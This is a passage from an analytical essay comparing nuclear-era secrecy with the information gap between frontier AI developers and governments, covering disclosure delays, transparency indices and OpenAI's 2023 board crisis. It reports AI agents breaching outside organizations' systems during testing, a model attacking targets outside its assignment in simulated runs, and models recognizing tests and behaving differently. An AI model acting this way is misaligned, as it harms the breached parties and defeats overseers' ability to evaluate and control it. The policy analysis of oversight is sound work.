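Shastri had no second group of nuclear scientists to check Bhabha's cost estimates, so he could only answer them with guesses. In other cases, the monopoly ended when people outside the holder's control learned the facts. They measured the facts independently, had a legal right to know them, worked for a competing agency, or heard from an insider. This took anywhere from weeks to decades.

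| How outsiders learned the facts | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | First Soviet bomb test, 1949 | 25 days from test to announcement, after two years of preparing to detect it |
| Independent measurement | Fallout from the Castle Bravo test, 1954 | About a month after the ash reached a Japanese port |
| Legal right to know | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 1946 for 18 legislators, 1977 for Congress's ordinary committees |
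| Competing agencies | The "missile gap" | Nearly four years, from late 1957 to September 1961 |
| Disclosure by an insider | Israel's bomb programme | About 20 years, until October 1986 |

### Radioactive dust from the first Soviet test

Wind carries some of the radioactive debris from an atomic explosion across borders. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, told the Army Air Forces to set up a system for detecting foreign tests (Burr, 2009). By the spring of 1949 aircraft were routinely collecting dust over the northern Pacific. The crews could do this without entering the Soviet Union or knowing anything about its programme.

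The Atomic Energy Commission's official history, in the Department of Energy's *Research*, describes the discovery of the first Soviet atomic test almost hour by hour. On 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet. The paper was barely radioactive enough to count as an alert, and natural events had caused all 111 previous alerts. More flights brought back stronger samples, and by early on 7 September a laboratory had found fission products. A reactor accident could also have produced these, so the Air Force sent every available plane to collect more samples.

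By 9 September the radioactive air had crossed North America and was heading over the Atlantic. Air Force officials wanted the British to sample it, but the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, feared that telling them might break the Atomic Energy Act. He telephoned the British representative anyway. Britain's next routine sampling flight was not until 14 September, so a more cautious official could have left the government without an independent check.

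That same day the CIA director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a report whose first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr, 2019). Los Alamos, a private contractor and the British analysed samples, and a Navy laboratory found fission products in rainwater. On 19 September a panel under Bush that included Oppenheimer concluded that the evidence was consistent with an atomic bomb exploding on 29 August.

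Some officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. An aide told Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, that 95 percent of the experts accepted the finding, but Johnson agreed with the 5 percent who did not. Houghton points out that on 20 September a CIA office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Truman was also unsure, and he wanted to delay an announcement because Britain had just devalued the pound and the United Nations was meeting in New York. But about 300 people knew of the finding by then, and the commissioners expected a leak.

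President Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September. In his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, he said of other countries getting the bomb, "This probability has always been taken into account by us." But his intelligence agencies had been telling him that the Soviet Union would probably need almost four more years.

The dust ended the argument Groves's forecast had started over when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, at least for people who trusted the scientists. The scientists could tell from it that the bomb had used plutonium, but not how many more bombs Moscow had. Within weeks, Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

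Truman also did not say how the United States had detected the test. The government kept the details secret for many years, so most Americans had to take the finding on trust. Soviet intelligence learned the method from its spies at the British embassy.

### Ash on the Lucky Dragon

The same physics exposed an American secret less than five years later. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT) but got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The government had told the public only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year.

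Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, with 23 men aboard. The boat had been 14 miles outside the Navy's official danger area. It reached the port of Yaizu on 14 March with a sick crew and ash on its deck, and a newspaper broke the story two days later.

Japanese doctors wanted to know what the ash contained so that they could look for a treatment, but American specialists would not tell them, for security reasons. So chemists at Tokyo University collected samples from the boat and worked on them day and night. In about a month they had identified 27 radioactive substances, according to *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments* (Okuaki, 2019).

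The American refusal had some military justification. TIME's *The U-Bomb* explained that a bomb powered mostly by fusion would not leave so many fission products, so the ash suggested that uranium had supplied much of the energy. According to the magazine Distillations, the local health department had called in Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, to test the boat's catch. Nishiwaki shared data with the physicist Joseph Rotblat in London, who used them to work out that the bomb had a uranium casing. The commission had been right that the ash could reveal the design, but its silence delayed the discovery by only about a year.

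The commission had less excuse for what it told the public about the danger. On 31 March its chairman, Strauss, told reporters that the only contaminated fish had been in the boat's open hold and that the boat had been well inside the danger area. Yet ten days earlier the American embassy in Tokyo had reported a Japanese promise not to export any fish with detectable radiation to the United States. Okuaki cites the historian Toshihiro Higuchi, who found the embassy's memo. Higuchi thinks the commission had too little data and declared the ocean safe for political reasons, but was not hiding measurements of contamination.

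Japan's Fisheries Agency then sent scientists to the area around Bikini. They returned on 4 July after 51 days at sea with the first survey of how far the contamination had spread. The commission published its own report on the fallout pattern in February 1955, with a statement by Strauss (1955). The report gave the area of dangerous contamination as about 7,000 square miles, larger than Connecticut.

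Japanese scientists could do this work because the ash had reached a port that the United States did not control. Japan had no atomic secrecy laws, and the occupation authorities had begun letting Japanese scientists work with radioactive isotopes in 1950. The foreign minister gave them little help, saying in April that Japan would not ask the United States to stop testing.

The people of Rongelap, an atoll about 110 miles from the Castle Bravo explosion, had no laboratories. American officials evacuated them two days after the fallout began, and American government doctors then collected the data on their exposure. On 20 April representatives of the Marshall Islanders asked the United Nations to end the tests, or at least to ensure proper warnings and compensation for the islanders. Fallout victims there received no compensation until the mid-1960s. Protests over the test helped start the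 campaign that led to a ban on atmospheric tests, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not sign one until 1963.

### Congress's right to know

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy fully and currently informed. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* explains that the committee had 18 members and sole jurisdiction over atomic energy bills. It was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could handle legislation, and it had access to Restricted Data that other committees could not see.

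The committee's right to be informed did not always mean that it heard news promptly. In September 1949 the commissioners worried about not telling the committee about the Soviet test, but the White House told them that Truman took full responsibility for the delay. McMahon, the committee's chairman, heard on 22 September, and other members heard the next morning, shortly before the newspapers did.

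The committee challenged official forecasts more effectively afterwards. When it questioned Hillenkoetter in secret on 17 October, he said his agency had been wrong by only "a few months", because its estimates had mentioned mid-1950 as a possibility. McMahon then read from the estimates, which called mid-1953 the most probable date. In 1945, McMahon had had no secret documents to use against Groves's forecast.

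However, members of the committee often used their access to demand more weapons and more secrecy. In February 1949, when the commission published an unclassified account of its work, Senator Tom Connally asked why it had to "go out and blah, blah all over the country about these bombs". McMahon suggested studying whether the government could publish the number of bombs, but Truman ruled out any debate on it. Hewlett and Holl report in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that in January 1953 the committee's acting chairman told Eisenhower that its staff had compiled a long chronology of the hydrogen bomb project. The staff used it to argue that the commission had not tried hard enough to build the weapon.

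Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1961, thought it might be the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. Another observer credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals. The Congressional Research Service notes that the committee became so powerful through its members' personalities and through circumstances, not by design, and that it "jealously guarded" its information.

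Critics came to see the committee as a second closed group. A senator outside it who doubted the commission's claims had to rely on 18 colleagues who had seen the evidence but could not share it. Those colleagues also wanted nuclear power to succeed, which gave them a reason to keep bad news quiet. In May 1954, officials sent the committee a report that some of the Lucky Dragon's crew might die, and asked it not to publicize this because of the "unfavorable repercussions". However, the committee held long public hearings on fallout in 1957, at which scientists who disagreed with the commission testified.

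The system lasted until the 1970s, when environmental groups and other legislators objected that the same few people were promoting reactors and overseeing their safety. Congress split up the commission in 1975, and in January 1977 the House took away the Joint Committee's power over bills. A law approved on 20 September that year abolished the committee and transferred its functions (U.S. Congress, 1977). The ordinary committees that took over its work received the right to be kept fully and currently informed, so this access no longer belonged to a single committee.

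The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept its reputation after Congress abolished it. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested it as a possible model for overseeing the intelligence agencies, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

### The missile gap

A competing agency can expose a monopoly holder's claims without help from Congress if it has the facts. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States, and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December the Washington Post published leaked details of the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower that warned that the United States was vulnerable to missile attack. Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, soon accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap".

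Nobody in Washington knew how many ICBMs the Soviet Union was building. In August 1958 the intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. They wrote such estimates jointly, but any agency could record a dissent. In August 1960 the CIA predicted 150 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961, the Air Force predicted 200, and the Army and Navy predicted 50.

The Air Force wanted money for missiles and bombers, and a large Soviet force would help justify the spending. The Army and Navy competed for the same budget, so each service had a reason to attack the others' figures, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model of advisers with opposed interests. Careful readers could also tell from the dispute that the evidence was thin. But even the lowest forecast of the Soviet force turned out to be more than ten times too high.

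Eisenhower had better evidence than his critics. Since July 1956, CIA pilots had been photographing the Soviet Union from U-2 spy planes at about 70,000 feet. They had photographed the main missile test range but found no ICBMs deployed elsewhere. Eisenhower could not publish this because the flights violated Soviet airspace. Soviet radar had tracked them from the start, and Moscow had protested in private, so the secrecy kept American voters from learning something the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, already knew. But if Eisenhower had discussed the flights openly, Khrushchev would have had to respond in public, and the United States might have lost its best source.

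The photographs might not have convinced critics anyway, because the pilots had covered only part of the Soviet Union and a critic could always say that the missiles were somewhere else. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, which ended the flights and made them public. Later that month Eisenhower showed a U-2 photograph on television, but it was of a naval air station in San Diego.

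Silence about uranium had helped Groves, but Eisenhower's silence made him look complacent. This may be because Groves was predicting a long American lead, which people wanted to believe, while Eisenhower was asking a frightened public to believe there was nothing to worry about.

In August 1960 the Air Force recovered the first film from Corona, a spy satellite. The mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 the agencies had film from several more missions and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, and they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. The Air Force dissented again and estimated about 50. The real number was about four. Ellsberg later recalled that in August 1961 General Power of Strategic Air Command had thought there were 1,000 Soviet ICBMs.

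Kennedy, by then president, had Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric tell the public in October that the United States was well ahead. Gilpatric did not release the satellite photographs either. People probably believed him more readily than they had believed Eisenhower because Kennedy's administration was withdrawing a charge that had helped its own side.

Competition between the agencies eventually worked because they were all cleared to see the same film and could not suppress one another's dissents. It worked too late to prevent the large American missile programme that McNamara felt unable to cut.

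### What insiders' leaks changed

The leak of the Gaither Report made the public more afraid of missiles that did not exist, so insiders can spread errors as easily as facts. A technician who discloses what he has seen at work can be more accurate. Israel built a reactor with French help near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and said it was for peaceful purposes. American inspectors visited several times in the 1960s without finding evidence of a weapons programme. According to later accounts, the Israelis had hidden the entrance to an underground plant where they extracted plutonium.

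Mordechai Vanunu worked at Dimona as a technician until 1985 and secretly took about 60 photographs there. In September 1986 he gave his story to the Sunday Times in London, which asked nuclear experts to check it. On 30 September an Israeli agent lured him to Rome, where her colleagues kidnapped him and took him to Israel. The newspaper published the story on 5 October and estimated that Israel had material for 100 to 200 bombs. An American estimate made public in the 1970s had been only 10 to 20.

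The new figure depended on Vanunu's account of plutonium production, about 40 kilograms a year, which would be enough for ten bombs at 4 kilograms each. But making that much would take a reactor of roughly 150 megawatts, almost six times the power Israel had declared. Vanunu knew the plant but had not counted the bombs. Independent estimates today are usually around 90.

After 1986 few outsiders doubted that Israel had a substantial nuclear arsenal, but Israeli policy barely changed. The government still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and it has not let international inspectors into the plant. American military aid continued. An Israeli court sentenced Vanunu to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

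A disclosure about Iran had faster results. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz, though its information may have come from a foreign intelligence service rather than from insiders. Iran had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency already had a legal right to ask about the site, and its inspectors visited in February 2003. That October Iran agreed to suspend enrichment temporarily. Israel had never signed the treaty, so nobody had a comparable right to follow up on Vanunu's disclosures.

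Some planned leaks never happen. When Ellsberg copied the Pentagon Papers, he also copied thousands of pages about nuclear war planning, which he meant to release later so that they would not distract from Vietnam. Ellsberg later said that he gave these pages to his brother, who buried them at a rubbish dump, and that a storm in 1971 shifted the ground so much that the pages could not be found. He did not publish his account of the plans until 2017.

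## What AI developers know that governments do not

The war plans that Ellsberg copied were government papers, and a president who insisted could see them. Comparable records about advanced AI mostly belong to companies. Frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, know many things about those systems that no official can simply look up.

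### What stays inside the company

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. Companies publish only some of this. They also have internal systems more capable than the ones the public can use.

Unreleased AI systems are probably the hardest for a government to see. Developers often use a new model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, a practice known as internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic published test results for Mythos and described a large jump in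 its hacking ability before releasing it, but the company chose when to disclose this and how much to say.

Regulators can trace AI products that are on sale, but they have almost nothing to follow when a company uses AI internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the legal problem this creates. To show that a law covers a system, a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator often has no power to demand that information until it has shown that the law applies.

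Companies also say little about how they train their models. They have sound reasons, since describing the data or techniques would help competitors and might help attackers. But Bengio and colleagues point out that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted material. It also makes safety measures harder to assess. Removing certain texts from the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but outsiders who don't know what the data contained cannot tell how well the developer did this.

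A newer kind of private information is how much of a developer's own research is now done by AI. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose, for example, how long their models work without a human steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies have reason to stay silent, because rivals could learn something about their methods from the answers, and admitting to little human oversight could attract regulators. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving regulators the details in confidence, but concede that regulators might still dislike what they find. A company that wants to keep making its own decisions therefore has the same motive for silence as the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model.

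*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish, using 100 questions such as how much computing power the final training run used and whether the company had named the outsiders who tested the model before release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

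Part of the fall in scores comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several questions harder and added four companies, including the two that came last. But on the same harder test, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29. Some companies also stopped disclosing specific facts. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

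The index counts only public information. A company could tell a government a great deal in confidence and still score badly, so the scores are better evidence of what the public does not know than of what officials do not know.

### Who knew about the 2026 incidents, and when

Incidents show the gap between what developers and governments know more directly, because they have dates. Several times in 2026, AI agents (software that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) got into other organizations' systems while developers were training or testing the agents.

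| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models, three organizations | From April | By 30 July | Not stated | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 or 12 August | 11 September, from an email sent the day before | By 24 September |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July for the attack, later in July for OpenAI's part in it |
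| OpenAI, a later incident in New South Wales | Not stated | Not stated | Within 48 hours, around the end of September | By 6 October |

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from them. An OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, early on 19 June Canberra time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the breach.

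For about 55 of those 84 days, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach either. It had the records, but it found the breach only when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. The war planners in Omaha had likewise failed to examine their own figures. A duty to report known incidents would not shorten this part of the delay unless companies also had to search their records for incidents.

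For the other 29 days, OpenAI had information that Australia did not. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is believable, since a hasty warning can send people after the wrong problem. But OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, no longer defended the delay when he appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

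The government also caused delays. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia read the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported the breach on 24 September, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced it in New York. Before the announcement, the agency's security chief had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement". This was ordinary caution while engineers were repairing the system, but it meant that the Australian public spent two weeks waiting for both its government and OpenAI to disclose the breach.

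Officials also relied on OpenAI's description of what the agent had done. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or credentials (passwords and similar keys). A briefing for the minister eight days later repeated this. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports a later statement in which OpenAI listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more by then, and it still said that the agent had not reached anyone's medical records. Services Australia had an independent source in its own logs, which it was checking against OpenAI's account, but it knew to check them only because OpenAI had written.

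Services Australia took the portal offline the day it confirmed the weakness, and presumably would have done so in August if OpenAI had written to it then. This is one of the few cases in which earlier information would almost certainly have changed a decision, though that decision was technical and had little to do with policy.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. Neither company had all the evidence, because Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion and OpenAI had evidence of who was behind it.

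Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites (The News International, *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*). Nothing contradicts him, but the legislators could not search the transcripts themselves.

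The News International also reports that in the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, though it is unclear whether that means 48 hours from the hack or from its discovery. Either way, OpenAI could evidently move much faster once it was under pressure, which suggests that habit and procedure caused much of the earlier delay.

The delay did not help OpenAI politically in Australia. If keeping quiet gave the company any influence over policy, the effect lasted about a month and then reversed. Albanese set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence. Information Age writes that the affair gave the government more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, and Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

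### Claims that only the developer can check

A developer can gain more by releasing information selectively. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. Nobody outside the company had the records of the work needed to repeat the exercise.

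The percentage of tasks that Claude leads depends heavily on how Anthropic divides up the work. If Claude leads 26 two-hour tasks and people lead 74 twenty-hour tasks, Claude leads 26 percent of the tasks, but those tasks account for only about 3 percent of the hours. Anthropic may have handled this sensibly, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell.

Other evidence is mixed. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff had an average fourfold productivity gain from using Mythos Preview. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and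 colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is a useful outside check, but it covers only two cases and cannot establish what happens inside Anthropic.

These numbers matter politically because they help indicate how much time governments have. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would need to restrain AI development before systems can automate AI research, and recommends that they track progress towards that point. Much like the senators who heard Groves's forecast, a government that has to rely on a company's figure must judge how urgently to act from an estimated date that depends partly on private information.

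Groves's listeners knew roughly what he wanted, but the direction of a developer's bias is less obvious. A high automation figure can impress investors and recruits, but it can also support an argument for slowing down or bring unwelcome attention from regulators. In the cheap-talk model, a decision-maker who knows which way her adviser leans can allow for it. Officials who do not know whether a company wants to sound more or less advanced cannot tell whether to adjust its figures up or down.

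Statements that a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability are even harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out a dangerous cyberattack ability in its Astra model. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, the highest on its own scale.

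The formula is reasonable for a cautious company, since waiting for proof of danger could mean waiting for an attack. But it covers a 2 percent chance of danger as well as a 60 percent chance. A poor test also rules out less than a good one, so a company that knows little about its model can make the same statement as a company that knows its model is dangerous. Outsiders later found some support for OpenAI's concern about Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model before release with its cyber safeguards switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

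A developer can also decide who gets to try a restricted model. OpenAI said it would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The safety reason is clear, because a model that can find weaknesses in software can help criminals as well as defenders. But the arrangement resembles a security clearance issued by a company, and it puts critics outside the group at the same disadvantage as people without a clearance. A researcher who needs the company's permission may also hesitate to criticize it.

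Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that companies present secrecy as a safety measure while benefiting from it commercially, citing OpenAI's limited release of GPT-4. Tran also thinks that when nobody can fully explain how an AI system works, authority passes to whoever controls auditing and certification. On that view, a developer that chooses its own testers keeps some of the authority that outside testing should take away. The argument is plausible, but Tran develops it mainly for countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India, which might act as intermediaries between the United States and China. It does not show that any company has changed a government's decision by choosing its testers.

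### The request for a slower pace

If private knowledge gave developers power over policy, that power should have been visible in September 2026. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed controlling and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI.

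Some of the people with the most private information about AI had asked for a slower pace, but President Trump, who had formal authority, refused. By 14 September, Axios reported, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. President Truman had similarly overruled the General Advisory Committee on the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

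The refusal is serious evidence that knowing more is not enough to sway a government. But it fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which deference depends on overlapping interests. Trump wanted rapid development, so private test results were unlikely to persuade him to slow it down. Developers may have more influence when they ask to continue, but their influence is also hardest to detect then, because a president who already wants rapid development would make the same decision without them.

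The developers may also have influenced the form of oversight after failing to secure a slowdown. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The accord was closer to Amodei's proposal for evaluators than to his request for a coordinated slowdown. It also required little of the government and left the companies in charge, so officials might have chosen something similar without Amodei's essay.

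Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Trump could therefore point to a well-informed developer who disagreed with others in the industry.

Developers could do some things without Trump's agreement. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, and it shelved the planned October release of a successor to Astra, as Reuters reported. Unless a law restricts it, a company has formal authority over its own training and releases, whereas Groves had no such authority over the bomb. Studying only whether developers persuade governments would miss this power. Competition limits it, though, because a company that stops alone may expect its rivals to overtake it.

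Money could also explain whatever influence the companies have. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, as many already do against regulation, and cites the political fund Leading the Future. The fund began in 2025 with more than $100 million, including money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposing side in early 2026. A legislator may vote the way a company wants because they believe its private test results or because they are thinking about the next election.

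Comparing different kinds of policy could help separate the influence of money from that of private information. Money should help a company about equally in disputes over data centres, where the facts are mostly public, and in disputes over internal deployment, where the company has nearly all the facts. If developers won more often in disputes over internal deployment, private information would probably be part of the reason. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and it would be difficult because legislators also care less about subjects that voters have never heard of.

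### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Groves ran the only project of its kind in the West, but several companies in at least two countries are building advanced AI. A senator who doubts OpenAI's account of the capabilities of current methods can ask Anthropic, Google or Meta, whose engineers will have relevant experience. Competitors are less useful for checking facts about a particular company. Anthropic does not know what is in OpenAI's training logs, and all the large developers share an interest in keeping some things private. The five members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that each wants to avoid a very low score but gains little from a high one.

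Outsiders can also test released models, which nobody could do with a bomb design. In September 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The model scored 99.9 percent with a setup that used features OpenAI had designed, but 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard setup, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison between companies. Anyone who had heard only the higher figure would have overestimated the model's lead. But outsiders cannot test a model they do not know exists, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently during them.

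A developer's lead is also short. Many companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, and Tran estimates that these trail the best private models by five to twelve months on standard tests. A government that waits a year can therefore examine something close to what a leading developer had in secret, but by then the developer has newer systems. Groves had a fixed set of facts about uranium that gradually lost their value, while AI companies keep producing new private facts. Bengio and colleagues note that major laws usually take years, so legislators may always be debating the abilities of models that companies have already replaced.

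AI comes much closer than the atomic bomb did to having a single secret that a spy could carry off. A finished model is a set of numbers called weights. Barnett says the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a thief would need only a small number to run it. A developer's advantage is therefore easier to lose than Groves's was, and developers have a better security argument for secrecy than many of the officials who guarded the bomb had.

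AI developers understand their own product less well than Groves understood his. Groves knew how much ore the Combined Development Trust had bought. An AI company has its model's weights and test scores, but Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a particular output, and that tests do not reliably find dangerous abilities before release. Companies therefore do not know some of what governments want to know, and forcing a company to open all its files may reveal less than officials expect.

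In other ways the government's position is weaker than it was in the 1940s. Truman could order Groves to hand over a document, and Congress could make the Atomic Energy Commission report to it. A private company can refuse to answer unless a law requires it to, and it can challenge the requirement in court. Democratic governments also depend on these companies for services and investment, so they have something to lose from a confrontation even when they have the legal authority to demand information.

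Officials can learn less about AI by counting materials than they could about nuclear weapons. A bomb needed a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, so an official who knew how much a country had could estimate the most bombs it could build. Barnett notes that most AI chips are fairly easy to find because they are in relatively few large data centres. But better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and the estimates he cites for this reduction range from a factor of 3 to 60 per year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 a year from now at the slower rate and fewer than 1,700 at the faster one. An official who had counted every chip would still have to ask the developers how good their methods were.

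## Who knows what inside an AI company or a state AI programme

When officials ask an AI company how good its methods are, the person who answers may not know. Engineers see test results before executives do, executives choose what to tell the board, and security rules keep many employees from learning what other teams are building. A state AI programme would probably have the same divisions, and security clearances would add to them.

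### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

Company directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they learn most of what they know about the company from that executive. In November 2023 a six-member non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Its members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, the technology executives Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley and the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They said, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work.

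In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that OpenAI's board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so directors could not tell how well these were working. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes a case that Toner was able to check. Altman told directors that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

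Some of the complaints have innocent explanations. OpenAI staff saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview of technology the company already sold, and few expected it to become famous. The company said Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary legal arrangement that brought him no financial benefit.

The outside directors got much of their evidence from other executives. Sutskever testified in 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the people involved. The directors no longer had to get their information through Altman, but they now depended on two of his colleagues. They could not investigate openly without alerting him, so they consulted almost nobody.

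This secrecy then worked against the directors, because employees and investors had heard none of the evidence and the directors would not explain themselves. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, even though the directors had the formal authority to dismiss him, and only D'Angelo kept his seat on the board. Better evidence might not have changed the outcome, because employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

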